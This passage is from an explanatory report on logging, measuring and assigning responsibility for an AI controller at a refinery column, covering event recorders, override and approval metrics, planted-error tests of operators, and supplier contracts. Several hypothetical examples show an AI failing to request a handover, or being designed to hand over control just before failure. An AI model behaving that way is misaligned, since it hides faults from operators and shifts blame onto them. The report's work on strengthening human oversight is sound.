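### The recorder in automated cars

Car makers already have to include part of such a log. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Every car with such a system must carry a recorder to establish how the system and the driver interacted. The rules took effect in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties.

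The recorder makes an entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure. Many entries also include a reason, such as whether the driver switched the system off by pressing the button or turning the wheel, or whether a takeover request was due to a system failure or a missing driver. The recorder also records when the system weakens or blocks the driver's input, which the regulation allows if that input would cause an imminent collision. A plant that blends the operator's commands with the AI's would need the same kind of entry. In the earlier blending example, the operator asked for a 10 °C cut and got 0.9 °C, so a log of the request alone would greatly exaggerate the operator's influence.

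Each entry has a timestamp accurate to within one second, and investigators must be able to identify the software that was running. The data must survive a crash and resist tampering. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A footnote mentions a proposed capacity of 2,500 entries, which should cover about six months of driving. The column's AI makes 1,440 rounds of decisions a day, so a recorder of that size would fill up in less than two days if it stored every round.

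The regulation does not require the recorder to keep camera images or the readings that led the system to steer as it did. Newer rules go further. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving were adopted in June 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describes recorders that also store continuous data on the vehicle's motion and sensors around events such as collisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group on recorders agreed to require images from 7 seconds before such an event to 7 seconds after it.

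Fourteen seconds of recorded data may be enough to investigate a car crash, but a plant has to keep the whole history. The upset at the column lasted 42 minutes, and the most important decision came three days earlier.

*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), from the European car suppliers' association CLEPA, warns that requiring non-essential data would needlessly raise storage costs. That is a fair concern for video from millions of cars, but it barely applies to a few gigabytes of refinery readings.

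The recorder's primary purpose, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, is to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, although others may use the data to decide liability. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, says the data help determine "operational responsibility" at the time of an incident, which is close to role responsibility. Knowing that the driver had control two seconds before a crash does not establish that the driver could have prevented it.

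### What each measure misses

A plant can calculate several measures of AI control from its log:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of actions | The AI's actions as a share of all actions | How much each action mattered |
| Override rate | Overrides as a share of the AI's decisions | Whether the overrides were right |
| Override accuracy | Correct overrides as a share of all overrides | Errors that nobody overrode |
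| Time to approve | The median time from request to approval | Checks made before the request arrived |
| Handovers | How many, who started them, and how long the other party took to respond | Handovers that should have happened and did not |
| Time left to intervene | Time until harm, minus the time needed to respond | Faults that also distort the estimate of time until harm |
| ResQu | How much uncertainty about the action remains once the AI's output is known | Whether the operator's influence did any good |

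Refineries have long tracked something like the first measure, the share of time that an advanced controller is switched on. According to an older article, Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance*, Shell reported an average of 86% in one survey, and a study of ethylene plants found 77%. But a controller can be on while its limits leave it almost no room to adjust anything. The Chemical Engineer's *Switching off* describes operators who gradually tightened most of a controller's limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, which is the most common problem its author has seen with controllers that adjust many settings together. If operators narrowed the column AI's range from 350–365 °C to 357–359 °C, the AI could be on all day but would have a range of only 2 °C instead of 15 °C. The plant would therefore need to log the width of the range as well as the time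 the AI is on. *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers* (Vargan, Puk and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for petrochemical plants that warns operators when badly chosen limits are costing money.

A high override rate can mean that the AI is poor or that operators distrust a good one. During a six-month evaluation at one of the car factories, engineers turned off a scoring rule meant to favour control policies that operators would accept. Operators then overrode 23% of the policies in use, although every policy had met the targets for accuracy and product quality. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management* treats this as evidence that an AI's score should account for operators' trust. The operators may also have known something the targets left out. Once a company selects its AI partly for acceptability, a low override rate is no longer good evidence that the AI is right.

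Time left to intervene is the most useful measure for judging whether an operator had actual control. In the upset above, it was nine minutes minus 15, or −6 minutes, when the operator switched off the AI. The plant has to calculate the time until harm from flow meters or another source that is unaffected by errors in the AI's level sensor. An estimate based on that sensor would have shown plenty of time all night.

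ResQu, the entropy measure of the operator's share, can hide periods when operators had much influence if it is averaged over a whole log. Suppose the AI makes 10,000 recommendations, half to act and half to wait, and operators reject 20, split evenly between the two kinds. The operators' share is 0.02. But if all 20 rejections came among 200 recommendations made during changes of crude oil, the share was 0.47 during those changes and 0 the rest of the time.

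The full model counts every reading the AI receives as part of the AI's output. With 930 sensors, the same combination of readings will almost never occur twice, so the log contains only one action for each combination. The simplest calculation then gives the operators a share of 0, whatever they do. To avoid this, engineers have to group similar readings first, and the result depends on how they group them.

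### Is the AI right, or is nobody checking?

In the same example, the operators approved 99.8% of the recommendations. Suppose their median time to approve was two seconds. That is too short to compare a column's inflow and outflow, although an operator who had been following the column might already have known that a recommendation was sound. The log is consistent both with an AI that is almost always right and with operators who click without looking.

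Ordinary performance reports could easily favour the second case. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which examines how companies measure their use of AI, warns that its own measuring system would give rubber-stamping the best score, because work gets finished with few escalations and no overrides. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends looking at rejection rates, reasons and review times together with individual cases, because a high correction rate does not prove good oversight.

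A direct test is to plant errors in a simulator and count how many the operators catch. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, also treats human review as a safeguard that must itself be validated. A plant could adapt the steps in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science. The tester works out the right answer independently, introduces one known error, and compares a neutral version of the task with one that explicitly asks for an audit. At the column, engineers could replay a normal shift with a false level reading, sometimes telling the operators to look for faults and sometimes not. Catching the error only when told to look would show that operators can find such faults but don't routinely check for them.

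Suppose operators catch 6 of 20 planted errors, or 30%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. The plant can conclude that its operators miss a large share of such errors, but it can't tell whether they catch one in seven or one in two. With 60 catches in 200 trials, the interval would narrow to about 24% to 37%, provided the results were independent, which they wouldn't be if a few operators supplied most of them. To show with 95% confidence that operators catch more than 90% of errors, the plant would need at least 29 trials, even if the operators caught every error.

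The test result helps to interpret the log. If all 20 rejections were correct, and operators catch 30% of real errors, as they did in the test, the AI made about 67 errors and the operators approved 47 of them. Because the catch rate is uncertain, they could have approved anywhere from 17 to about 150. If the 20 rejections were mistakes, the AI may have made hardly any errors, so engineers have to review the rejections too. They can also check a random sample of approvals against independent measurements. If all 300 approvals in a sample were sound, the error rate among approvals would probably be below 1%, which could still mean up to 100 errors in 10,000 approvals.

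Simulator results probably overstate how well operators catch the AI's errors. People who know they are in a simulator expect trouble, and 20 errors in a few sessions is far more than a real plant would produce. The test must also include plenty of sound recommendations, because an operator who rejected everything would catch every error.

Confidence is a poor substitute for such a test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people supervised an AI that wrote software. They felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal the particular fault. An operator who responded to a doubtful recommendation by rereading the same level display would make a similar mistake.

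### How actual control drifts

The written rules for a plant can stay the same for years while the operator's influence shrinks. Approvals get quicker as the AI proves reliable, and operators may give blanket approval to categories of decision. *Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025), which proposes an AI for running small satellites, expects operators to approve its actions one by one at first and later in groups. It notes that this blurs the line between an AI that recommends and one that acts. The developers had not yet put the plan into practice.

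Operators' skills also fade. In *Under the Hood with MPC* (Control Global, 2012), a specialist says that once a conventional advanced controller does the work, operators quickly lose the feel for how far to move a setting by hand. Stewart and colleagues worry more broadly that reliance on AI in power grids could condition people not to understand the system it runs on. An operator in that position could still switch the AI off but would know much less about what to do next.

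Drift can also go the other way, as it did when operators gradually tightened their controller's limits.

Some of the most detailed field data on drift come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code, the AI company's programming tool, which by default asks the user to approve each action:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
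|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the AI ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the AI | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic argues that experienced users had changed their method of control, letting the AI run and stepping in when something went wrong. A manager who looked only at approvals would conclude that they had given up control. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the AI's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

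Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but the data don't show whether the interruptions caught the errors that mattered. The experienced users are also the ones who liked the tool enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from the others from the start. Most mistakes in software are easier to undo than an overfilled column. In a separate sample covering many uses of the company's models, only 0.8% of the AI's actions appeared irreversible. A refinery operator who used the same method would need to notice trouble before the column was full.

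*The human in the loop illusion*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article, reports that users approve 93% of the tool's requests. This figure is ambiguous in the same way as the 99.8% at the column.

### What should trigger a review

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, combines scheduled checks with checks after serious incidents (*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses a medical example). A plant could add triggers that come before any incident:

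- a new version of the AI, or any change to its limits
- a change in the number of units each operator watches
- a median approval time shorter than it takes to read the request
- an override rate that rises or falls by more than chance would explain
- any event in which the time left to intervene was negative
- a case in which the AI's readings left the range of its training data and it did not request a handover.

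The number of recommendations operators reject can vary by chance more than managers might expect. If they normally reject 20 in 10,000, anything from about 11 to 29 is unremarkable, so a drop from 20 to 15 does not warrant an investigation. Unusual behaviour by the AI is also a weak reason to investigate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that people who monitor an AI need a signal that distinguishes bad actions from merely unusual ones. For example, Google's AI made extra-cold water in winter, which was unusual but saved energy.

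A new version of the AI should be tested even if it is about as accurate as the old one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Nobody has established how often to repeat such tests when nothing has changed, as *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) acknowledges. Testing twice a year seems a reasonable start for a refinery, because operators already have regular training in which engineers could plant a few errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists possible responses to poor results, including retraining the AI, redesigning its alerts, narrowing its use and suspending it.

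### Surveillance, gaming and blame

A log that shows what an operator saw at 2:14 a.m. can also show how long the operator was away from the desk. Staff have good reason to dislike being tracked this way, and the plant can collect less data than the technology allows. Under Regulation 157, for example, a car must check whether the driver is attentive, such as by following their gaze, but the required entries record only that the system asked an unavailable driver to take over. Where national law requires it, the data that investigators retrieve after a crash must omit the date and anything that identifies the driver, and must give times relative to the crash.

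A plant could similarly report its routine measures by shift or by unit, and attach names only in a formal investigation. This would protect operators less where only two people work in the control room, since everyone would know who worked each shift.

Operators can also game any measure that affects their pay or their record. They can wait before clicking if managers want longer approval times, or reject a few harmless recommendations each shift if managers want more overrides. Planted errors are harder to game, as long as they change between sessions, because the operator has to find the fault to score well. Managers may also misuse these measures. If their company has promised savings from AI, they may welcome a falling override rate and not ask why it fell.

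The greatest danger for operators may be an employer's selective use of the log. After an accident, a company could present 9,980 approvals as proof that its staff had examined and accepted the AI's decisions. The operators' lawyers could cite the two-second median as evidence against this, but only if they could obtain it. Operators or their union should therefore have access to the whole log as soon as the company does, and somebody outside the company should hold a copy that nobody can alter.

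The log must also record managers' decisions as closely as operators' actions. A log that timed every click in the control room but left out overdue repairs, staffing cuts and changes to limits would make operators look like the cause of almost everything that went wrong. In the column upset, a company would have most reason to leave out the entry from three days earlier.

A company should keep simulator results out of disciplinary files. Operators who could lose their jobs over a missed error would treat each session as an exam, and their scores would reveal little about how they work on an ordinary night shift. Some operators neglect their work, though, and the company needs to be able to act when the log shows, for example, that someone was watching films during an alarm.

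## How can responsibility be assigned before anything goes wrong?

A plant can assign responsibility in advance by listing every duty connected with the AI, naming who holds each one, and checking that the holder can perform it. After an accident, lawyers on both sides will probably use the list to argue about who failed to do what, though it does not settle who pays. Researchers at the University of York have developed a method for making such lists.

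### Who is responsible, in what sense, and for what

*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and lists what each part can mean. The actor can be an AI system, a person or an institution. "Responsible" can have any of the four senses used in the column example, which come from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The occurrence can be a decision, action or omission, or a consequence such as an injury. The paper marks an AI's decisions, actions and omissions with an asterisk to distinguish them from those of people and institutions.

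Porter and colleagues rule out some combinations. An AI can cause harm and have tasks. But it cannot have legal duties or owe compensation, because no legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot have moral duties or deserve blame, because it cannot choose to act differently. Liability applies only to consequences, since it requires that harm has actually happened. For the distillation column fire, some of the remaining combinations are:

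| Actor | Sense | Occurrence |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | Causal | Cutting the outflow (action*) |
| Maintenance manager | Causal, role and moral | Putting off the repair (decision) |
| Operator | Role | Not switching off the AI (omission) |
| Refinery company | Legal | The contractor's burns (consequence) |

Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it and had the control and foresight that Matthias requires. To deserve blame, the person must also have fallen short of a duty or a general standard of care, as the manager did.

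Porter and colleagues also treat causation as necessary for legal liability. This requirement is too strict for employers, who can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the harm, as Ryan, Porter and colleagues point out in *What's my role?* (2023).

The York team tried the method on an invented shipping accident. An operator on shore is steering a crewless ship by remote control and sees that it will hit another vessel. The connection fails before the operator can act, and the ship's AI takes over. Poor maintenance has left the ship's cameras coated in salt, so the AI cannot identify the other vessel in time. The collision kills several of the other vessel's crew.

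The operator is not morally responsible for failing to send a command, because there was no connection. But Porter and colleagues then ask whether the operator could have warned the other crew, and add that possible omission to the diagram. The diagram can be used to clear someone only of the things that the people who drew it thought to include. Porter and colleagues also expect the victims' lawyers to be tempted to sue over the cameras, because tracing the AI's failure to a person would be much harder. Lawyers might focus on the column's level sensor for the same reason, even if the AI's design mattered more.

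### Drawing the duties

In *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues adapt this approach for safety engineers, who must show a regulator or independent assessor that a system is acceptably safe. Their diagrams use a different symbol for each kind of actor, rectangles for tasks and events, and a document symbol for anything an actor produces, such as a warning. Labelled arrows show who is responsible for what and in which sense, who uses what, and who is subordinate to whom.

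The engineers first draw a diagram of the planned duties, then redraw it with a failure included. In the first diagram for the Uber crash in Tempe, the car's software has the task of warning of a collision and the safety driver has the task of watching for one. In the second, "Warning of collision" becomes "(Late) Warning of collision". The label on the software's arrow changes from "task" to "causal", and the label on the driver's changes to "moral". Uber appears only as an institution because the accident report named no individuals at the company.

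The labels depend heavily on judgment. In 2023, Ryan and colleagues assigned Uber only causal responsibility for its poor risk assessment, because staff may have been acting under pressure. In the later paper, the team adopted a broader definition of moral responsibility and held Uber morally responsible for the same risk assessment, because it is reasonable to ask the company to justify itself even if the explanation turns out to be that staff were under pressure.

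A second case concerns accidents that have not happened. An AI predicts which diabetes patients will develop complications. Its training data had about 20 times as many records from less deprived patients as from more deprived ones, and the records from more deprived patients had more gaps. The diagram helped to show that nobody had the job of collecting data for the AI, because clinics had kept the records for ordinary care. Ryan and colleagues gave the AI's developer the new task of compensating for the gaps.

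The 2023 version relied more on doctors. It proposed that they catch wrong predictions by talking to patients and using their own expertise, but warned that these extra tasks might overload them. A refinery could easily create the same risk by writing "operator to check" beside every hazard.

The team uses a set of prompts to check whether each task is insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, badly timed or incorrect. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs a trial on a real safety case.

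Many companies use a simpler table called RACI, which records who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) recommends such tables for AI, with a column for each party and a row for each scenario. Ryan and colleagues consider them inadequate for AI's long supply chains. A RACI table also has no place to record whether the people named in it can carry out their assigned roles, though a plant could add one.

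### Duties for the distillation column

Five parties share the work at the column. A supplier makes the AI, and an integrator connects it to the refinery's control system. The refinery company owns the plant, a process engineer sets the AI's limits, and an operator watches the column. *Physical AI* (2026) suggests a similar division for robots and other AI that acts on the physical world, in which developers document what a model can do, integrators validate its connections and operating limits, and maintenance providers track updates.

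A first draft for the column might look like this:

| Duty | Holder | Authority? | Information? | Time? | Skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test the AI with false sensor readings | Supplier | Yes | Only if the refinery shares its fault records | Yes | Yes |
| Make the AI request a handover outside its training range | Supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check that the column stays safe when the AI stops | Integrator | Only during installation | Needs documents from both companies | Depends on the start-up date | Yes |
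| Repair key sensors, or keep the AI off until someone does | Refinery company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Set the AI's ranges and its cap on total change | Process engineer | Yes, with a second signature | Only if the supplier explains how the AI behaves near its limits | Yes | Knows the column better than the AI |
| Answer a handover request within three minutes | Operator | Yes | Only if the request gives a reason | Not during an alarm on another unit | With regular practice |
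| Notice and stop any bad decision by the AI | Operator | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |

The operator should not have the last duty, because they can properly check only 60 of the AI's 720 rounds in a shift and see the same level reading as the AI. The company could instead install an alarm that compares the column's inflow and outflow, and give the operator the duty of responding to it. A colleague could answer handover requests while the operator deals with another unit.

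The company has everything it needs to repair the sensors, so it would have little excuse for not doing so.

The four questions leave out conflicts between duties. Porter and colleagues would also ask whether a duty is clear, suits the situation and is compatible with the holder's other duties. The process engineer's manager may expect a higher yield, which gives the engineer a reason to widen the AI's range. The second signature helps only if the signer isn't under the same pressure.

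### Testing the allocation on three failures

Suppose the level sensor drifts and the AI starts cutting the outflow. Each reading is within the range the AI saw in training, but the combination is new, because the level appears to be falling while more liquid enters the column than leaves it. The AI does not request a handover. The company complains that the AI was outside its training range, and the supplier replies that every reading was inside it. Both are right, because the duty to request a handover was too vague. A better version would require the AI to request one whenever the level reading contradicts the flow meters by an agreed amount for five minutes.

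The other duties are easier to apply to this failure. If the sensor was overdue for repair, the company failed in its duty. If the refinery had shared its fault records and the supplier never tested the AI with a false level, the supplier failed too. The operator did nothing wrong unless the independent alarm sounded and the operator had time to respond.

In another failure, the AI requests a handover, but the operator dismisses it and carries on with other work. Whether this was careless depends on the AI's record. If the AI had made 40 requests that week and 39 were needless, checking each for ten minutes would have taken more than six hours. The supplier would then have to explain the false requests, and the company would have to explain why it tolerated them. But if this was the first request in a month, gave a clear reason and came at a quiet moment, the operator had what they needed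 to answer it and deserves some of the blame.

The dismissal also exposes a fault in the handover rules. They require a cut in the column's feed if nobody acknowledges a request within three minutes, but they do not specify whether dismissing the request counts as acknowledging it. If it does, the AI may give up control to an operator who has not taken it. The screen should have one button for "I have control" and another for "not now", and only the first should stop the three-minute countdown.

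The third failure begins when the supplier updates the AI to keep more liquid at the bottom of the column, which steadies the flow to the next unit. The AI performs better on average, but after a fault the column now overfills in 25 minutes instead of 40. If the alarm reaches the operator 12 minutes after the fault, and the operator takes 10 minutes to diagnose the fault and 5 to correct it, the correction comes two minutes too late.

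The first draft did not require anyone to recalculate that time after an update, and the integrator left after checking the original installation. Before the company accepts an update, the supplier should therefore have to describe how it changes the AI's behaviour, and the process engineer should have to recalculate the available time. The company should also keep the old version ready.

Some companies may lack the authority to refuse an update. Under its *Software and Cloud Services Agreement* (2026), the American company Rockwell Automation installs changes to its cloud services itself, while customers install changes to software on their own computers. Rockwell promises to make reasonable efforts to notify paying customers of material changes in advance. It also promises not to make the software materially worse, but an update like the one at the column could improve the software and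 still make the plant less safe.

### Four rules for who answers

Even a good list of duties does not settle who should bear the cost when something goes wrong. Four simple rules would give these results:

| Rule | Drifting sensor | Dismissed request | Supplier's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator answers, having the final say | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| The owner answers for everything on site | Refinery company | Refinery company | Refinery company |
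| The maker answers while the AI is in control | Supplier | Supplier, if the AI kept control | Supplier |
| Each answers in proportion to contribution | Mostly the company and the supplier | Depends on earlier false requests | Mostly the supplier, and the company if it skipped its checks |

Holding the operator responsible is fair only for narrow duties that the operator could perform, such as answering a clear handover request at a quiet moment. A broader rule would make it clear who is in charge, as with a ship's captain. But a captain can refuse to sail in an unsafe ship, whereas the operator cannot order a sensor repair or reject the AI. The operator would be liable for other people's failures, and everyone else would have less reason to be careful. The rule would also encourage operators to switch off the AI at the slightest doubt, and no operator could pay for a refinery fire.

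The owner chooses the AI, sets staffing levels and controls the maintenance budget. If the owner is liable for everything that happens on site, an injured contractor knows immediately whom to sue, and the owner cannot shift the blame to a supplier or a night-shift operator. But the owner usually cannot inspect or correct the AI, and a supplier that never pays for its mistakes has less reason to fix them, though it could still lose customers.

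The supplier can correct a fault once for every plant that uses its AI, which is a good reason to hold it responsible while the AI is in control. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act takes a similar approach to cars. At a refinery, however, the supplier would be liable for failures of sensors it does not maintain. It would also have an incentive to make the AI hand over control just before something goes wrong, so the rule would have to keep the supplier responsible until the operator has had time to respond. Suppliers might also add an "accept" button for operators to press and argue that their AI only gives advice.

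Dividing responsibility in proportion to contribution seems the fairest rule because several parties may be at fault in the same accident, but there is no agreed way to measure contribution, and people care about more than causation. Qi and colleagues describe a framework by Franklin and colleagues with nine factors, including role, knowledge, foreseeability and capability, but no formula for combining them.

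Proportional shares can also discourage precautions. In the negligence example, a $40,000 sensor prevents an average of $100,000 in fire losses. If the company expects to bear 30% of any loss whatever it does, the sensor saves it only $30,000, so the company has no financial reason to buy one. The problem is smaller if failing to buy the sensor increases the company's share, which is a reason to base shares on breaches of duty and not on causation alone.

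A combination would probably work best for a refinery. The owner would compensate injured people first, then recover part of the cost from the supplier or integrator if either had breached a written duty. The operator would pay nothing but could face discipline for neglecting a duty that passed all four tests. This arrangement works only if the owner's contracts let it recover the money.

### What supplier contracts say

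Standard contracts can make that recovery difficult. Rockwell's agreement requires the customer to assume "complete responsibility for decisions made or actions taken" using information from its software. That wording fits an AI that recommends a setpoint to an operator, but it applies less clearly to an AI that moves a valve itself, because the customer may not have made any decision.

If the software does not meet its limited warranty, Rockwell Automation must make reasonable efforts to repair it, replace it or find a workaround. If those efforts fail, the company may end the agreement and refund part of the prepaid fees. Suppose a refinery paid $600,000 for a year of similar software that failed after three months and caused a $20 million loss. A refund for the remaining nine months would be $450,000, or about 2% of the loss.

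The refinery may get the supplier's software through an integrator. Customers who buy Rockwell's software as part of an integrator's product can hold only the integrator responsible for defects in that product. The integrator could be a small firm that cannot afford to pay a large claim. Rockwell also generally forbids reverse engineering, so neither the integrator nor the refinery can take the software apart to see why it failed.

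Suppliers have a reasonable case for limiting what they owe. They cannot see whether a customer repairs its sensors, and they cannot take on the risk of a $20 million fire at every plant that buys a $600,000 product unless they raise the price a great deal. But these reasons justify a limit on the amount better than they justify making the customer responsible for the supplier's own mistakes.

Honeywell's *Conditions of Sale* (2024), for its process control business in the United States, give the buyer three business days to inspect finished work. The work counts as finally accepted if the buyer does not properly object in that time, or if it puts the software into production at any time. At Yokkaichi, the AI made recommendations for six months before it took control. Under Honeywell's standard terms, a buyer that ran such a trial in a working plant might have accepted the software on the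 first day. Acceptance would weaken the buyer's position if the trial went badly, though it need not end every claim.

These are starting points for negotiation. Rockwell's order form overrides its standard agreement where they conflict, and Honeywell lets the buyer and seller agree on different acceptance tests. A refinery with enough bargaining power could ask for:

- acceptance only after the AI has passed tests with false sensor readings
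- the right to refuse an update or return to the previous version
- a description of how each update changes the AI's behaviour
- access to the supplier's logs after an accident
- compensation, up to an agreed limit, if the supplier breaches one of its listed duties.

A contract between the refinery and the supplier does not bind the injured contractor, who never signed it. The contractor could still sue the supplier for negligence or a defective product. In the European Union, a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape product liability to an injured person.

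### What insurance can and cannot do

Insurance can pay the contractor quickly and keep a small integrator from going bankrupt. But an insurer that then tries to recover the money in the refinery's name generally has only the refinery's rights. If the refinery has agreed to accept a refund as its only remedy, the insurer is likely to recover no more than that refund.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose the refinery's policy covers all but the first $1 million of the $20 million fire. The $40,000 sensor would still prevent $100,000 in expected losses, but only $5,000 of that (1/200 of $1 million) would be the refinery's own money. The refinery would have a financial reason to buy the sensor only if that reduced its premiums by more than $35,000, or if the insurer refused to cover the column without it.

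Insurers set such conditions for familiar hazards using engineers' inspections and records of past accidents. They have few accidents involving AI controllers to learn from, so they may charge too much, exclude the AI from the policy, or cover it without asking the right questions. The list of duties would give insurers specific things to check, starting with whether the sensors are in good repair and whether anyone recalculated the operator's time after the last update.
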